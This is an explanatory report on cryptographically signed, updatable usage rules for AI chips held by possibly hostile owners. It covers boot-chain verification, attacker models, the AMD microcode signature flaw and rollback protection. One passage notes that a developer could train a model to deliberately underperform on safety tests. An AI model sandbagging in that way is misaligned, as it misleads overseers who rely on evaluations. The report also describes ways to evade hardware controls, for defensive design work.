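# Signed, remotely updatable rule sets for AI accelerators that adversaries may physically possess

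## What a signed rule set on an AI chip is and who might attack it

A signed rule set is a set of conditions under which an AI chip may operate. The chip stores both the conditions and the code that checks them. An outside authority can change the conditions after the chip leaves the factory, but the chip accepts only changes with a valid cryptographic signature.

Cases like the following motivate signed rule sets. A company abroad lawfully buys ten thousand chips for training AI models. Two years later, its government withdraws from an agreement on AI, or it emerges that the company bought the chips for someone the exporting country has barred. The exporting government now wants the chips to stop working, or to work only in groups too small to train a large model. It cannot enter the building that houses them, and the people who can would prefer that the chips keep working as before.

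Sending an "off" command does little, because the owner can unplug the network cable and a chip that receives nothing keeps running as before. The more serious proposals therefore require the chip to get fresh permission periodically to keep running, and they bundle the current rules with that permission.

### Chips, firmware and signatures

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for video games). Firmware is low-level code that runs on the device itself and manages its hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an accelerator typically has several components with their own firmware, and that firmware is a better place for rule-checking code than ordinary software. Owners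 can rewrite ordinary software, but many devices run firmware only if its maker has signed it.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits the message, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one chip design that uses the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA. The private key is a large random number d, and the public key is a point Q on a curve, computed by adding a fixed point G to itself d times (Q = dG). Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover d from Q in any useful time, though a large quantum computer could.

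The chip can therefore store Q without hiding it. An owner who dissects the chip and reads every bit can learn how to recognize an approval but not how to make one. The owner must not be able to replace Q with their own public key, however, because they could then sign their own approvals. For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. Some circuit must still act on the result of the check, and that circuit can fail, or an attacker can make it fail, even when the cryptography is sound.

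### A limit, a rule set, a license and a report

Four mechanisms easily blur together in discussions of "governable" chips.

A chip's maker sets a fixed hardware limit before sale. When export rules kept Chinese firms from buying NVIDIA's H100, they could still buy the weaker H800, which had about half the H100's bandwidth between chips. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, using about an eighth as many GPUs as Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped communication with computation and chose a model design that activates only a small part of the network at a time, and nobody could respond by tightening the limit on chips already delivered.

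An updatable rule set could store the same sort of limit as a number that someone can change later. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one version in which chips communicate at high speed only within a group of a certain size, and the exporter can update that size. If developers learn to train on smaller groups, the exporter lowers the number.

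A license is a signed message that lets a particular chip run for a limited time or amount of work. Intel already sells access to some features of its processors this way. A rule set can require a license, so the two often appear together, but a license by itself controls only whether the chip may run and for how long.

Attestation is a device's signed report of its identity, firmware and settings. Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the machines in its data centers. Attestation doesn't prevent anything itself, so whoever receives a bad report has to act on it by other means.

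The differences matter most when the owner stops cooperating:

| Mechanism | Can the authority change it after sale? | What happens if the owner takes the chip offline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware limit | No | The limit stays as it was |
| Updatable rule set | Yes, by a signed update | The old rules stay in force and the new ones never arrive |
| License | Yes, by renewing or withholding it | The chip stops when the license runs out |
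| Attestation | It imposes no limit to change | The reports cease and the chip runs on |

Only the license can influence the hostile owner in the opening case, and it cannot impose a new limit by itself. Designs therefore usually combine an expiring license with rule updates, so that the owner can renew the license only by accepting the new rules.

### Where the proposals come from

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, shaped much of the policy discussion. They were concerned with export controls, which are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country and, for lack of more precise tools, restrict harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from running unless its firmware and any applicable license were current. They argued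 that much of the necessary circuitry already existed in commercial products and that leading firms could close the gaps in 18 months to four years. The hard part would be protecting the module from an attacker who physically has the chip.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo published in August 2024 on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, extended the goal from export control to agreements among rival powers. It set two conditions. Any technically viable way to bypass the check, even sophisticated tampering, must permanently disable the chip. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The original concept came from David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency.

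*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, turned this into an outline design. A second processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and monitors all data passing between them. It accepts new firmware only if k out of n authorized parties have signed it, and it blocks the accelerator if the owner does not install an update about every three months. The report also warned that forced updates could be used to impose ever more intrusive rules. It suggested a permanent right to return any chip to some minimal rule set, such as a cap on how many chips may work together.

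By the following year the group had become more cautious. The version that ARIA commissioned, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), made enforcement optional. The same hardware could instead help owners prove what they had done, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. Ansari reports that the group thought fully automatic compliance checking on the chip was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty. A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), addresses the technical risk that an attacker would need to defeat only one security processor. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for current authorization.

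The proposed rules vary a good deal in how hard they are to check. The memo lists caps on the total arithmetic in a training run and on the size of its dataset, licenses for computations above a certain size, standard safety tests built into large training runs, and encryption that lets only approved devices use a finished model. Checking an expiry date is easy, but verifying that a model passed a safety test honestly is an open research problem, according to the 2025 report, because a developer could train the model to underperform. A signature guarantees who approved a rule, but not that the chip can detect violations. The enforcement mechanisms are also mostly unbuilt. In April 2026, Ansari classed both hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as needing further research and development.

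### Who attacks, and with what

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company dodging a regulation. Its report distinguishes three settings by how much adversaries will spend and how much they care about being discovered. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and badly want to stay unnoticed. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to hide what they are doing. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

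Petrie and Aarne describe how many people a cheater could involve in each of these settings. A company that cheats on domestic rules has to fear whistleblowers, so it can tell only a few trusted employees, though they note that the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens. It can also tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might employ hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design the chips it wants to subvert. A state that has openly broken the treaty could employ thousands of experts.

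The opening case belongs with that last state, and this affects which defenses are worth having. Ansari argues that, as with nuclear inspections, the hardware need only be tamper-evident, meaning that its protection can be imperfect so long as an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. That standard seems right for a government that wants to stay in the treaty, but it does little against one that has thrown the inspectors out. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through, wherever the chip must guarantee future behavior.

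Motive is one half of a threat model. The other is what the attacker has to work with:

- Software access, which every user has, including someone who rents chips through a cloud. It allows a search for bugs in the firmware, and for workloads that the rule-checking code misjudges, such as a forbidden training run arranged to look like permitted work.
- Physical possession. Ansari considers commercially available tools sufficient to disturb a chip's voltage during a check, or to infer secrets from its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.
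- Laboratory equipment of the kind that chipmakers use to diagnose faulty products. With it an attacker can strip the package, probe individual wires and edit circuits with a beam of ions. O'Gara and colleagues note that these tools are getting cheaper.
- An insider at the designer, the factory or the packaging plant, who can plant a weakness before anyone has bought the chip, or an insider at the body that issues approvals.
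- A stolen signing key. No check of the signature on the chip can help here, because the forged approval is mathematically genuine.

These are not rungs on a ladder. An attacker with no laboratory at all may still have bribed the right person.

### Why possession changes the problem

Most security on commercial chips protects the owner from others, such as a thief or another tenant of the same cloud. With usage rules, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the user is the likely attacker. Manufacturers have mostly not designed for that. CNAS cites a white paper on the security features of the H100 generation in which NVIDIA declares "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

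Owners control the chip's power supply. They can switch the chip off, along with any alarm that needs power, or lower the voltage briefly at a chosen moment. They also control which messages reach the chip, so they can block a warning that a key is no longer trustworthy. They may control the chip's clock too. If they keep setting it back to February, a license valid until March never expires, which is why the flexHEG memo calls for a clock inside the tamper-protected area.

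A burglar in a data center has minutes, but the data center's owner can keep attacking the chips for as long as they are worth unlocking. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years and count this in the defenders' favor, because attackers must start again when a new generation of chips patches the old flaws. Three years is still a long time to practice, and an owner of ten thousand chips can ruin fifty while learning and lose only 0.5% of them.

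### Fleet-wide and per-chip attacks

An attack is fleet-wide if, once someone has found it, it frees many chips from their rules with little extra effort. Examples are a stolen signing key that every chip trusts and a firmware bug that anyone can trigger with a file. In a per-chip attack, the attacker must repeat the physical work on every device.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the distinction. Let R be the one-time cost of research, c the cost of working on one chip, p the chance that the work succeeds, and V the value of a chip that a failed attempt destroys. Freeing n chips takes n/p attempts on average, so the total cost is about

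R + (n/p) × [c + (1 − p)V].

Suppose, with invented figures, that developing an attack costs $10 million, applying it costs $2,000 per chip and succeeds nine times in ten, and each failure destroys a chip worth $30,000. Each freed chip then costs about $5,600 on top of the research, and ten thousand cost about $66 million including the research. If a better enclosure cuts the success rate to one in two, the cost per freed chip rises to $34,000, more than the chip is worth (though a buyer under embargo may value it above the list price). A fleet-wide attack has almost no per-chip cost, so the total stays near $10 million for ten thousand chips or a million.

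The number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on their aim. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing a valuable model may take only one, while escaping a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions.

Researchers disagree about how far physical attacks can scale. Ansari holds that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable states, and worries more about a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, and think a determined state could set up a systematic process for disabling the protections. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Rebuilding a card is far cruder than editing circuits inside a chip, so these reports don't refute Ansari, but they are a reason to assume that a state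 could industrialize any attack a trained technician can repeat at a bench.

Laboratory work on a single chip can also lead to a fleet-wide attack. If an attacker extracts a secret that all the chips share, or extracts firmware and finds a bug in it, they can attack the other chips without using the ion beam again.

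## How an accelerator checks signatures before it runs firmware

Firmware enforces the rules, so signing the rules is useless if an owner can load firmware with the license check deleted. An accelerator therefore has to authenticate its firmware at every start, before any of it runs.

### Checking one file

The chip first runs the firmware file through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, for instance, always produces 384 bits. The chip then uses the public key to check whether the signature supplied with the file is valid for that hash. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the file; otherwise it stops.

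NVIDIA signs its firmware with the RSA signature scheme. An RSA public key is a very large number N and a small exponent e. N is the product of two primes that only the signer knows and can use to compute a private exponent d. The signer pads the firmware's hash to the length of N to get a number m, then computes the signature s = m^d mod N (the remainder after dividing m^d by N). The chip computes s^e mod N. The two exponents undo each other, so the result equals m if the holder of d signed that hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce such an s without d.

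The signature covers only the file's hash, so a signature for one file is also valid for any other file with the same hash. The scheme is therefore secure only if nobody can construct two files with the same hash.

Secure boot checks signatures in a chain. A short program in read-only memory runs first and checks the first piece of updatable firmware, which checks the next piece before starting it, and so on. A flaw at one stage exposes every later stage, so a flaw in the read-only program is the most serious, and the manufacturer can't fix it on chips already sold.

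### The chain on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell have a small processor dedicated to security, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the server's main processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the later steps on an H100 by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. The driver is the software on the server that operates the GPU. The sequence runs like this:

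1. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the driver waits.
2. The driver puts two firmware files in the server's ordinary memory. One is a first-stage program, the First Mutable Code (FMC). The other is the resource manager, which will control the GPU from a second on-chip processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP).
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key (about 3,000 bits long) and a signature.
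4. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and lets it run.
5. The FMC copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

In the last two steps, the chip copies a file before verifying it. The owner controls the server's memory, so if the chip verified a file there and then copied it, software on the server could swap the file in between.

Some boards add an earlier check by a separate security chip. According to a respondent in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about the H100's root of trust, this chip, the CEC, starts before the FSP and controls the flash memory that stores the firmware. The CEC and the FSP's read-only code both authenticate the FSP's firmware. For ordinary buyers, the second check is extra protection. For usage rules, the check inside the GPU matters more than the CEC's, because an owner with a soldering iron can reach the wiring between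 two chips on a board far more easily than wiring inside the GPU.

The driver had more to do on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. It extracted code from the card's own firmware storage, managed two processors on the GPU, and ran a loader on one of them that started the resource manager on the other. The most trusted code carried a signature that the hardware itself verified, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The simplified diagrams for both generations have three links, and Ampere's chain is longer mostly because of the extra stages around those links and the number of steps the driver had to arrange. Hopper reduced the driver's part to a single exchange of messages. This helps against a hostile owner, who can rewrite the driver and try the steps in any order or with malformed inputs, but the remaining code can still have bugs.

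### Where the trusted key comes from

The public key in step 3 comes from the driver, which runs on a machine the owner controls. If the FSP accepted any key that matched the signature, the owner could substitute their own key.

The chip must therefore compare the key it receives with something the owner cannot change. Manufacturers commonly use fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the factory sets once and nobody can reset. The fuses can store a 384-bit hash of the key instead of the whole key, because the chip can hash the key it receives and compare the two hashes. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes read-only boot code and fuses together as the root of trust for the company's automotive chips.

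Less is public about the data-center GPUs. The Linux kernel documentation states that the FSP verifies the signature against "the provided public key", but doesn't name the anchor behind that key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so there must be an anchor somewhere. They also mention a key fused onto the GPU, but it serves to establish the GPU's identity and may be unrelated to firmware signatures. The Linux documentation also doesn't give the algorithm for the earliest check, which is on the FSP's own firmware. Gu and colleagues found that the later handoff from the GSP to another security processor, SEC2, happens inside the chip, where it can't be observed. They also found that NVIDIA's patents and an NVIDIA conference talk give conflicting accounts of which processor sets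 up the GPU's confidential mode, though they consider this conflict harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A government that wanted to rely on the chain would still have to ask NVIDIA for the missing details, and a rival government would have to trust NVIDIA's answers.

To check a rule set, the chip also needs a trusted copy of the regulator's key. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, puts that key inside the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. This requires no new hardware, but it gives the manufacturer final authority, because anyone who can sign firmware can replace the regulator's key. Storing the key in permanent memory, as O'Gara and colleagues propose for the issuer's key, would remove that dependence on the manufacturer. But if someone stole the matching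 private key, nobody could replace the permanent key unless the chip held spares.

### What the H100's documentation promises

The evidence that the H100 could already support a signed rule set comes largely from one sentence in NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card. That sentence lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" among the functions of the CEC, which authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware storage before allowing the GPU to boot from them. The brief also lists recovery, remote attestation and secure firmware updates through a management channel separate from the main system.

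Petrie infers from this sentence that the H100 has the most important features for a licensing scheme. He reasons that it can reject modified firmware and must also have some lasting memory that the owner can't rewrite, because rollback protection is impossible without it. He adds that nobody outside the company knows how much of that memory is free for recording used licenses. Another weakness in the inference is that the brief attributes the features to the CEC, a separate chip, so the protected memory may be there and not on the GPU. The memory's location hardly matters against software attacks but could matter a good deal against an owner willing to rework the board.

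NVIDIA says it began authenticating firmware with AES, a cipher that uses a single secret key, in its Volta GPUs. The later Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, and Hopper added the on-chip root of trust.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but the file may still have a bug. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, notes that secure boot cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that its maker has not revoked it. The accelerator also checks the signature only when the file loads. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe hardware that prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, but an attacker who finds a bug can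 misuse the firmware without changing it, by sending it inputs its programmers did not expect.

Old approvals are a related problem, because signatures don't expire. Petrie points out that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip whose version counter still permits it.

A signature also does not show that a rule is sensible. If an official leaves a zero off a cap on the number of connected chips and the required parties sign the file, every chip will enforce the wrong cap.

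### AMD's microcode flaw

A more basic failure of signature checking in AMD's processors let attackers load microcode patches that AMD had never approved. Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions inside a CPU, and only AMD should be able to patch it after sale. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in the read-only code that loads the patches.

AMD used RSA for the signatures, and nobody broke RSA. The weakness was in the hashing. As in NVIDIA's boot message, the CPU received a public key that it had to compare with a stored value, and it hashed both that key and the patch. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the explanation by the researchers at Google who found the flaw. For both hashes AMD had used CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect tampering by outsiders. It cuts a message into blocks M₁,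 M₂ and so on, and encrypts its way along them:

Cᵢ = AES_K(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Here K is the secret key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and the result of the last step (which has a small extra adjustment) serves as the hash. The output is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know K. Anyone who has K can also run the encryption backwards, so they can change the message and then choose another block that restores the original final value. A proper hash function has no key and can't be reversed in this way.

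Every CPU needed the same key, K, to perform the check, so a laboratory would have to extract it only once. The Google team noticed that the key in an old first-generation Zen CPU was an example key from a publication by the US standards body NIST, and that AMD kept using it until at least the fourth generation. The team used K to make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's real one, and patches with the same signature as something AMD had signed. Their demonstration patch made the CPU's random-number instruction always return 4.

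AMD says the attack requires local administrator privilege, which a server's owner always has. It did not require opening the chip. Once the method existed, attacking each additional machine cost almost nothing, so the attack could be used across an entire fleet. The affected server chips span the first through fifth EPYC generations, with the fifth added in an April 2025 correction.

AMD repaired the flaw by replacing CMAC in the checking routine with a secure hash function. It also updated a separate security processor on the chip, so that the new routine is in place before the main cores can load a tampered patch. This order mattered because a hostile patch that loaded first could have interfered with the fix.

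Google reported the problem on September 25, 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17, and the two companies disclosed it publicly on February 3, 2025. The secret had partly leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS listed the fix on a public download page.

Cloud customers can tolerate this outcome because they can ask for an attestation report and refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix. Under a usage-rule scheme, however, the owner benefits from the flaw and would decline the update. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warned that attackers might also return repaired systems to a vulnerable state. A signature check that fails this way can therefore stay broken on the chips whose owners want to evade the rules, unless something forces them to update.

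### Choosing a signature scheme for a long-lived chip

The AMD case was an implementation error, but a signature scheme itself can also become breakable during a chip's life. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA, so Petrie and Aarne recommend that the processor enforcing the rules use quantum-secure public-key cryptography if possible.

NIST published two standards for such signatures in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. NIST approved an older hash-based scheme, LMS, in 2020, and it suits firmware especially well.

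| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Designed to resist quantum attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | about 384 | 384 | No |
| ECDSA, 384-bit curve | 96 | 96 | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, small 256-bit version | 64 | 29,792 | Yes |
| LMS, about a million signatures per key | 56 | roughly 1,800–2,800 | Yes |

Size and speed are fairly minor factors in choosing a signature scheme. Even a 30-kilobyte signature is small compared with megabytes of firmware, and the fuses need to hold only a hash of the public key. With the usual exponent, 65,537, an RSA check takes 17 multiplications of large numbers. ECDSA takes many more, though of smaller numbers. An LMS check takes a few hundred to a few thousand hash computations. All three are fast enough for a chip that boots once a week.

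The harder constraint is that the signature check is permanent. Petrie and Aarne estimate, very roughly, that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a chip generation remains useful for frontier AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A chip whose design starts in 2027 could easily still be in use in 2034. The US National Security Agency's timetable for national security systems, published in 2022, calls for firmware signing to use only quantum-resistant schemes by 2030. A NIST draft from November 2024 would disallow RSA and ECDSA signatures after 2035. Neither timetable binds an ordinary data center, but a treaty partner would have reason to question a lower standard for a control on strategically important hardware.

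A forged signature is useful only against a chip still in service, so RSA is acceptable for a chip that retires before a quantum computer can break it. Encrypted messages are more exposed, because someone can record them today and decrypt them when such a computer arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, and both timetables are based on quantum computers. A mathematical advance that let ordinary computers break RSA would come with less warning. Newer schemes can also be broken, as Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant signatures, was in 2022 by an attack that ran on a laptop over a weekend.

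A hash-based scheme such as LMS looks like the best choice for the first link, where the code can never change. Every signature scheme already depends on its hash function, so a hash-based one adds almost no new assumption. Each LMS signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing one can allow forgeries. A key good for 2²⁰ signatures, about a million, would be more than enough for firmware releases. If the same key also signed a monthly license for each of a million chips, it would run out in a little over a month. Licenses could use ML-DSA instead, with the checking code in updatable firmware so that an update could replace ML-DSA if it were later broken.

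### Where the rule-checking code could run

The boot chain can authenticate rule-checking code wherever it runs, but the code's location determines what it can observe and how easily an owner can disconnect it.

The quickest option is to use a processor already on the GPU. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores based on the open RISC-V design. Some of them make up the GSP, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Signals that never leave the chip are also harder to tamper with. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for licensing in firmware might take three months and a more robust version six. The drawback is that this approach depends on the manufacturer, which must write or at least sign the code, and on a proprietary chip that outside auditors can't easily inspect. That seems acceptable for export controls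 run by the manufacturer's own government, but much less so for a treaty between rivals.

The network card is a more independent candidate because companies other than NVIDIA can make one, as Amazon does for its own servers. It handles the accelerator's traffic with the wider network, at up to 800 gigabits per second on recent NVIDIA models, and can be set up to read the accelerator's memory directly. But it can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, and GPUs in the same server or rack often communicate over separate links. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocks other makers' devices from reading GPU memory. An owner can also remove the card, so the GPU would have to be designed not to work without it. A server's plug-in management module is even easier to replace with a custom version, but its readings are easier to fake because it is off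 the main data path.

Petrie and Aarne prefer a separate "guarantee processor". Because it has only one job, it can be small enough to audit, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing the accelerator's secrets. It need not be fast by AI standards, since rechecking the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks on a Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Rivals who trust no single factory could install three such processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority answer.

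The designers still have to decide how tightly to attach the processor to the accelerator. A plug-in version could reach existing accelerators soonest, but an attacker can disconnect it more easily. If the processor is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, the same factory masks produce both, so the processor is harder to remove and a corrupt supplier would find it harder to divert chips before the control was added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware of this kind would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on firmware and whatever protection the existing boot chain gives it.

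## Installing new rules and blocking a return to old ones

A changeable rule set needs a way to install new files on the chip and a way to stop the owner from restoring old ones. Makers of cars, servers and small connected devices have published standards for both, but most of these standards assume that the owner wants the update. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017 draft; final version released as NIST Special Publication 800-193 in May 2018) notes that permission to update usually rests with the device's owner. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), published by the internet standards body IETF, even lists firmware installed without the owner's approval as a threat. When the rules restrict how the owner uses the chip, the owner's power to refuse updates is the problem. The methods in these standards can still be used, but they lose some of their protections.

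### One update from publication to activation

Suppose a chip runs release 7 of a rule set, which lets it exchange data at high speed with up to 256 other chips. The authority publishes release 8, which lowers the cap to 64. A careful update, using steps from Regenscheid's draft and from Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in vehicles, could go as follows:

1. The authority prepares the package and a short description of it, called a manifest. The required parties sign the manifest.
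2. Someone delivers both files. Any channel will do, because the chip relies on the signature and not on the messenger. In one of Uptane's examples, a carmaker ships USB drives to owners during a recall, and a data center with no internet connection could receive updates the same way.
3. The chip checks the manifest's signature and fields. It then copies the package into a spare slot in its storage and compares the copy's length and hash with those in the manifest. Release 7 stays untouched in its own slot.
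4. The chip restarts from the spare slot. Secure boot checks the file again, since the owner may have altered the storage in the meantime.
5. Release 8 runs on trial and tests the essentials, such as whether it can read a license and receive another update. If it crashes or fails to confirm in time, a timer restarts the chip from the old slot.
6. After the confirmation, the chip raises its version counter from 7 to 8 and from then on refuses release 7.
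7. The chip issues a signed report of the version it now runs. Uptane puts a nonce or a counter in each such report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Regenscheid's draft requires the updating code to survive even a power failure halfway through a write. The spare slot helps because the chip never overwrites the version it is running. Guidelines from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also call for a return to a known good state if a step fails.

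### What the signed description must contain

The manifest contains the package's hash, so one signature protects both. Moran and colleagues match each field to the attack that it stops. The main ones, adapted to a rule set, are these:

| Field | What the chip checks | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | It is no lower than the stored number | Reinstalling an old release with a known flaw |
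| Maker and chip model | They match the chip's own identifiers | Loading a genuine file meant for a different chip |
| Hash and length | They match the package received | Swapping the package or filling up the storage |
| Expiry date | It has not passed | Presenting an outdated release as the newest one |
| Kind of change | The content is what the field declares: code, parameters or keys | Making the chip treat data as code |
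| Storage location | The signer may write there | Overwriting the wrong component |
| Other files required | They are present in the right versions | Combining parts that do not work together |

The expiry date stops a chip from installing an old release after a certain day, but a chip already running that release can keep running it. Moran and colleagues make the field optional because it is useful only on a device with a trustworthy clock. They also advise giving the last release for an abandoned product no expiry date. A regulator would need a similar plan for when it closes or a treaty lapses.

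Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chip could require different approvers for different kinds of update.

These fields are well established but still lack a well-established common format. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a compact encoding, which was still an IETF draft in June 2026.

### A counter that can only rise

The version check is only as reliable as the memory that holds the stored number. Ordinary flash memory is not enough, even if the chip signs its contents, because an owner could copy the whole memory before an update and write it back afterward, and every signature would still be valid. Petrie raises this problem for records of used licenses, and it applies equally to version numbers.

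Fuses avoid the problem because each one can change from 0 to 1 but never back. They cannot hold an ordinary binary counter, since going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean resetting three of them. The chip can instead count how many fuses it has blown, so 64 fuses allow 64 increases over the chip's life.

Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Raising the counter four times a year for eight years would use 32 bits, while raising it weekly would use 416. The authority can save bits by raising the counter only when a release fixes a flaw or tightens a rule. If a release loosens the rules, the owner has little reason to return to the older ones.

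The chip should raise the counter only after confirming that the new version works. If it raised the counter at step 3 and release 8 then failed to start, it could run neither release 8 nor the previous release. Regenscheid's draft notes that going back to an earlier version can rescue a device from a faulty update, and raising the counter early would remove that option.

Waiting until a trial succeeds to raise the counter gives a hostile owner little advantage. They could cut the power during every trial so that the counter never reaches 8, but this only leaves them with release 7, which they could have kept by declining the update. However, the authority must not treat installation as proof of a completed update. Petrie recommends that owners use attestation to show that the counter itself has risen, and notes that the manufacturer may first have to include the counter's value in the chip's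 reports.

An irreversible counter also makes some mistakes permanent. If a thief briefly controls the signing key, or an official mistypes a number, the chip could accept a release numbered 4,000,000 and then reject every genuine release that follows. The Update Framework, a widely known design for securing software updates, calls the deliberate version a fast-forward attack. Its clients can recover by deleting some stored version information after the authority replaces the affected keys. A chip can't restore a blown fuse, so it would be safer to let each update raise the counter by only one step. A thief would then need a separate signed release and a successful trial to blow each fuse.

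If release 8 turns out to be a mistake, the authority can still go back to release 7 by signing its code again as release 9.

### The chip that never installs the fix

Suppose release 7 has a bug that lets a certain workload escape the license check, and release 8 fixes it. Rollback protection blocks release 7 only on chips whose counter has reached 8, so the owner of any other chip can keep running release 7.

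Moran and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which the attacker uses an update to introduce a flaw. For example, a chip that has sat in a warehouse may still have release 5, which does not contain the bug in release 7. Even if release 8 has been out for months, the version check permits release 7 because it is newer than release 5. The owner can therefore add the bug by installing release 7.

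Their remedy depends on the attacker. Against a network intruder, the device can show the user the expiry date and ask for confirmation. They suggest an online check, for instance with a trusted timestamp server, when the user is the attacker. Requiring fresh online confirmation before any installation would keep release 7 off the warehouse chip. It would not affect the chip that already runs release 7, which doesn't need to install anything. That chip would need an expiring license that specifies a minimum version.

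### Replaying, withholding and mixing

An owner can avoid release 8 by misusing genuine files in any of several ways, without forging anything.

Replaying means giving release 7 to a chip that has already updated to release 8. Withholding means preventing any notice of release 8 from reaching the chip. The chip receives the same files as before, or none, and all the signatures remain valid. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack. Mixing means combining parts that the authority never released together. For instance, an owner might install release 8's list of limits with release 7's checking code, which was written before one of the limits existed and does not enforce it.

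Work on The Update Framework began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. It divides the authority to sign among four roles:

- The *targets* role signs a list of genuine files with their hashes and lengths.
- The *snapshot* role signs the current version numbers of all such lists, and so fixes which ones belong together.
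- The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot and soon expires.
- The *root* role signs the list of keys that may act in each role, and can replace them.

A device starts with the root file, then checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the list of files and the package, in that order. It rejects a timestamp with a lower version number than the last one it accepted, which stops an attacker from replaying an old one. An expired timestamp suggests that someone is withholding updates. The snapshot must match the hash in the timestamp, the list of files must have the version number given in the snapshot, and the package must match its hash in the list. A mixture of files from different releases fails one of these checks.

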